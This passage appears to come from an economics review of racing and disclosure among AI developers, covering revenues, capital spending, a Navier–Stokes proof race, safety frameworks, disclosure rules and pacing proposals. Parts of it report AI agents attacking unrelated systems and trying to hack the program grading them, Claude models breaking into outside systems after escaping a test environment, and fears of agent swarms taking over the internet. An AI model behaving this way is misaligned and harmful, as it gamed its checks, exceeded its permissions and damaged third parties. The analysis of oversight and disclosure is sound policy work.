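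Firms learn from rivals' failures, and in drug development this saves a good deal of money. Whether disclosure makes society better off also depends on how much of the benefit firms lose by racing, and none of these studies measures how disclosure and racing interact. Krieger comes closest by comparing crowded and less crowded markets. The number of competitors made little difference to how companies responded when a drug with the same target failed, but it is a crude measure of how much the runner-up loses.

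A direct test would need to vary both disclosure and the reward for coming second. Hegde and colleagues study a change in disclosure, and Hill and Stein use the structural genomics groups to compare scientists with stronger and weaker reasons to race, but neither study varies both. *PLoS Biology* announced in 2018 that it would consider papers from scooped teams, which raises the reward for coming second. If funders also required some laboratories to report their failed attempts, economists could check whether those reports hurried work more in fields where journals reject scooped papers than in fields where journals accept them.

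## How AI developers have behaved

The evidence on AI developers consists of a few years of announcements, company policies and press reports about a handful of firms, whereas economists can study thousands of races between scientists in a public archive. This evidence is enough to check some of the models' assumptions, such as whether the runner-up earns nothing, but it seldom shows why a company acted when it did.

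### What the runner-up earns

OpenAI and Anthropic have both earned billions from competing products. OpenAI reported that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, when Anthropic's was about $9 billion. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, while Anthropic reported an annualised figure above $30 billion. The companies count sales through cloud providers differently, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic, the runner-up in 2025, seems to have overtaken OpenAI within months.

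However, sales overstate the payoff to second place in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, because that payoff is net of costs and both laboratories spend enormous sums on computing power.

Investors' valuations are harder to interpret. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking funding at about $1.4 trillion. Investors may expect both companies to prosper, but they would pay the same prices if they expected only one to win a prize worth $3.4 trillion and gave Anthropic a 59% chance and OpenAI 41%.

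Rivals have also caught up quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as o1. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that such open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. This estimate compares only released models, so it excludes any unreleased models at the leading laboratories.

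A short lag limits how long a leader can charge for being ahead, but the lag might not stay short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If this process gives one developer a permanent lead, the race could still end with a single winner, even though several firms now earn revenue from it. Developers also act on what they expect, as did the structural biologists who overestimated how much being scooped would hurt them.

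### Problems that developers share

No developer knows how much customers will pay for more capable AI or how dangerous it will be. Much of the answer to each question is the same for all the leading laboratories, because they train similar systems in similar ways and sell them to similar customers.

Recent accidents support the view that the danger is common to all developers. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He argues that every leading developer should act as if this had happened to it. He is treating a rival's bad result as evidence about his own project, as in the bad-news race.

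Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Incidents at three companies suggest a common weakness, though it may lie partly in how they set up their tests and not only in the models.

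None of this is a failure as defined in the model, because a developer can hope to fix the problem. All three companies continued to develop frontier models.

The incidents are also weak evidence of how often developers disclose bad news. When a model breaks into another company's system, the developer can't count on keeping it secret, because the victim may notice and go public. A developer can much more easily hide a dangerous result that never leaves the laboratory.

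### Building capacity and releasing early

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that computing power will remain important. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $300 billion on capital investments in 2025. By early February 2026, they had told investors to expect roughly $500 billion that year. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's share also pays for warehouses.

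Executives have openly acknowledged that they may be spending too much. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He said that if superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be poorly positioned for the most important new technology.

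Amodei put more weight on the opposite risk in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a laboratory that bought computing power for revenue it expected next year could go bankrupt if the revenue came a year late. The two executives face much the same uncertainty about demand, but Meta can pay for a mistake out of its advertising profits, so the harm from a bad investment is partly private to each company.

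At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Jensen Huang said that the world still needed trillions of dollars of AI infrastructure. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said the test for a bubble was whether the benefits of the boom spread beyond technology companies.

Zuckerberg's reasoning sounds like preemption, but a company with no rivals might also build early if it expected a huge market and thought a shortage of capacity would cost more than a surplus. To show that rivalry causes over-investment, we would need to know how much Meta would build if nobody else were building. If the spending turns out to be excessive, the waste could be duplicated cost, data centres built too soon, or a project that nobody should have funded.

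This spending is also not evidence that companies release models too early. Companies can use a data centre to train a new model, serve existing customers or run safety tests, and they can keep adding chips while holding a model back. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview while continuing to expand its computing capacity. Most theoretical models of AI races are about the decision to develop or release a dangerous system, but capital spending shows only what a company will be able to do.

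OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety. Basu notes that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

### A rumour that started a race

The clearest case of a developer reacting to news about a rival involves a mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem, whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit, was one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million award each.

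Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related questions using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and from The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

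| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain key results on two related sets of fluid equations |
| 22 August | They verify the first AI-generated proof with Lean, a proof-checking language |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster contacts a mathematician at OpenAI, having heard that news of the work had reached the company |
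| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean, and its researchers speak with Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing about outside progress. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Altman explained that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could too. Companies rarely confirm so directly that a rival's news prompted them to act.

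But OpenAI also said it wanted to test a new internal model that was much stronger than its predecessors. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the proof to this model. Without the rumour, the company might have tried the same problems a few weeks later, so the episode shows that the rumour affected the timing but not by how much.

The rumour also seems to have been exaggerated. The results of 15 August were about related equations, and Buckmaster described them as significant progress toward the problem, according to Scientific American. But OpenAI believed the pair had a full solution. An inaccurate rumour can therefore prompt a real effort, as false claims about Soviet missiles did in the 1950s.

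In Song and Zhao's model, a success encourages a rival by showing that the goal is feasible. The rumour could have encouraged OpenAI in the same way without revealing any mathematics. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for others to find the flaw, because they can set AI agents to look for it.

Responding was also cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Its executives put the cost of running about 10,000 agents in the millions of dollars. Willison calculates that the agents' output on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. About 43% of that output went on Navier–Stokes, and its $6.5 million price is several times the official prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize and was competing to show what its model could do.

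A developer can start agents on a new problem within hours, but training a new frontier model takes longer. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI or any other developer would start a training run earlier after hearing a similar rumour.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about what else OpenAI learned. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the new model had trained on them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

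The other dispute is over credit. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI's researchers wanted to leave Alpöge off a possible paper because of his job at Anthropic. The Pioneer notes that the participants' accounts of these private conversations differ.

After their proof passed the Lean check, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been turning machine-written arguments into readable papers, but they published in a hurry once OpenAI had a result. This fits Hill and Stein's finding that scientists cut corners when they race, although here the hurry affected how readable the work was, not whether the proofs were right. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a declaration on 11 September warning that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics.

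Nobody in this case announced a failed approach, so the episode doesn't test what happens when firms disclose failures.

### How rivals responded to the Mythos announcement

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 concerned a danger. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing at the same time to help defenders patch the software in which the model had found flaws.

Ding records that OpenAI soon responded by expanding its own programme for giving trusted cybersecurity users access to its models, and that Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

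OpenAI's expansion of the programme may not have been a response to Anthropic's news. OpenAI had been running the programme since February and could have planned the expansion before April. Even if the news did prompt it, giving defenders better tools is different from rushing out a more dangerous model.

Altman's remark suggests that a competitor can take a warning as an advertisement for the sender's technology, which is the inference behind Ding's warning model. The remark may also mean that Altman doubted the danger. A rival who doubts the warning would see less risk in speeding up than the rival in the model, who believes it.

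Ding concludes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published benchmark results, so if OpenAI did speed up, it might have been reacting to those. The best evidence would be internal OpenAI plans dated before and after 7 April.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some developers' safety policies take their rivals' behavior into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

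Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, the company might lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without adequate ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

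The same reasoning applies in the earlier example, where two firms share the harm from a bad project and neither gains by holding back. But it is weaker if each system can cause its own accident, because a second unsafe system then adds to the danger. A company that lowers its standards also gives its competitors a reason to lower theirs.

These clauses show that developers expect competition to put pressure on safety and want their commitments to depend on what rivals do. They aren't evidence that any company has released a model sooner because of these clauses, though OpenAI's requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly would make such a case easier to find.

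The evidence about testing is more direct. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test new models for dangerous capabilities. It had given testers up to six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. These explanations could both be true. Shorter testing is a sign of racing only if it is also worse, which we can't tell from the number of days alone.

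In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu summarizes this as a case of a developer going ahead despite private evidence of danger. The race models would explain it by the fear of losing to a rival, but executives might also have disagreed with the warnings or ignored them for reasons unrelated to competition.

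### What developers disclose, and to whom

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. They find that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

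The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office detailed reports on their riskiest models, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish only summaries of the model reports, and only where needed to manage risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

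In May 2026, several leading developers agreed to give the US government access to frontier models before release. The consultancy EY describes these agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, as voluntary. An executive order later formalised the opportunity for such reviews. The administration had shelved an earlier draft of the order because officials and companies worried that it would slow innovation.

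The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the accord isn't specifically about machines that surpass people.

Mascellino lists the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to:

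- Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei described it as a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast companies develop AI or requires them to tell one another what they find.

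Evaluators who work inside a company could learn much more than outsiders who test a finished model. Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how the developer trains models and whether it keeps its promises, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. He committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not its rivals did the same, and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

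| Arrangement | Who gets the detailed information | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's government, for incidents | Frameworks and risk summaries |
| EU code | The AI Office | Some summaries |
| CAISI agreements | The US government | Nothing automatically |
| White House accord | The company's auditors and board | Nothing automatically |
| Embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes | The evaluators | Whatever the evaluators publish |

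Most of these arrangements keep the details from competitors, so they are closer to Ding's confidential channel than to Bobtcheff and colleagues' full disclosure. None requires a laboratory to tell its rivals when a research approach has failed, so the rivals may waste time on the same approach.

### Proposals to slow down together

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined in. Amodei said he would also prefer slower progress, but that a binding agreement with China would be very hard to enforce. He thought American companies could work out a slowdown among themselves if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips.

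By September, Amodei was proposing a plan. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

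The plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators. The second would have companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, and the third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support.

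Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

The executives' statements fit the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm prefers pacing together to racing together but won't slow down alone. A company that only wanted its rivals to slow down could say the same things. A company can support a limit that doesn't yet exist without giving anything up, so these statements are much weaker evidence than a delay that rivals could verify.

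Verifying that companies are keeping to an agreed pace would require checking models they have not released. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model that the company called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and Mythos was unreleased when Anthropic announced it. In both cases competitors learned of the advance when its developer chose to reveal it. Evaluators embedded in the companies could detect such advances sooner. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies, and the companies allowed it, they might be able to confirm to each company that the others were keeping to the agreed pace, without passing on any technology.
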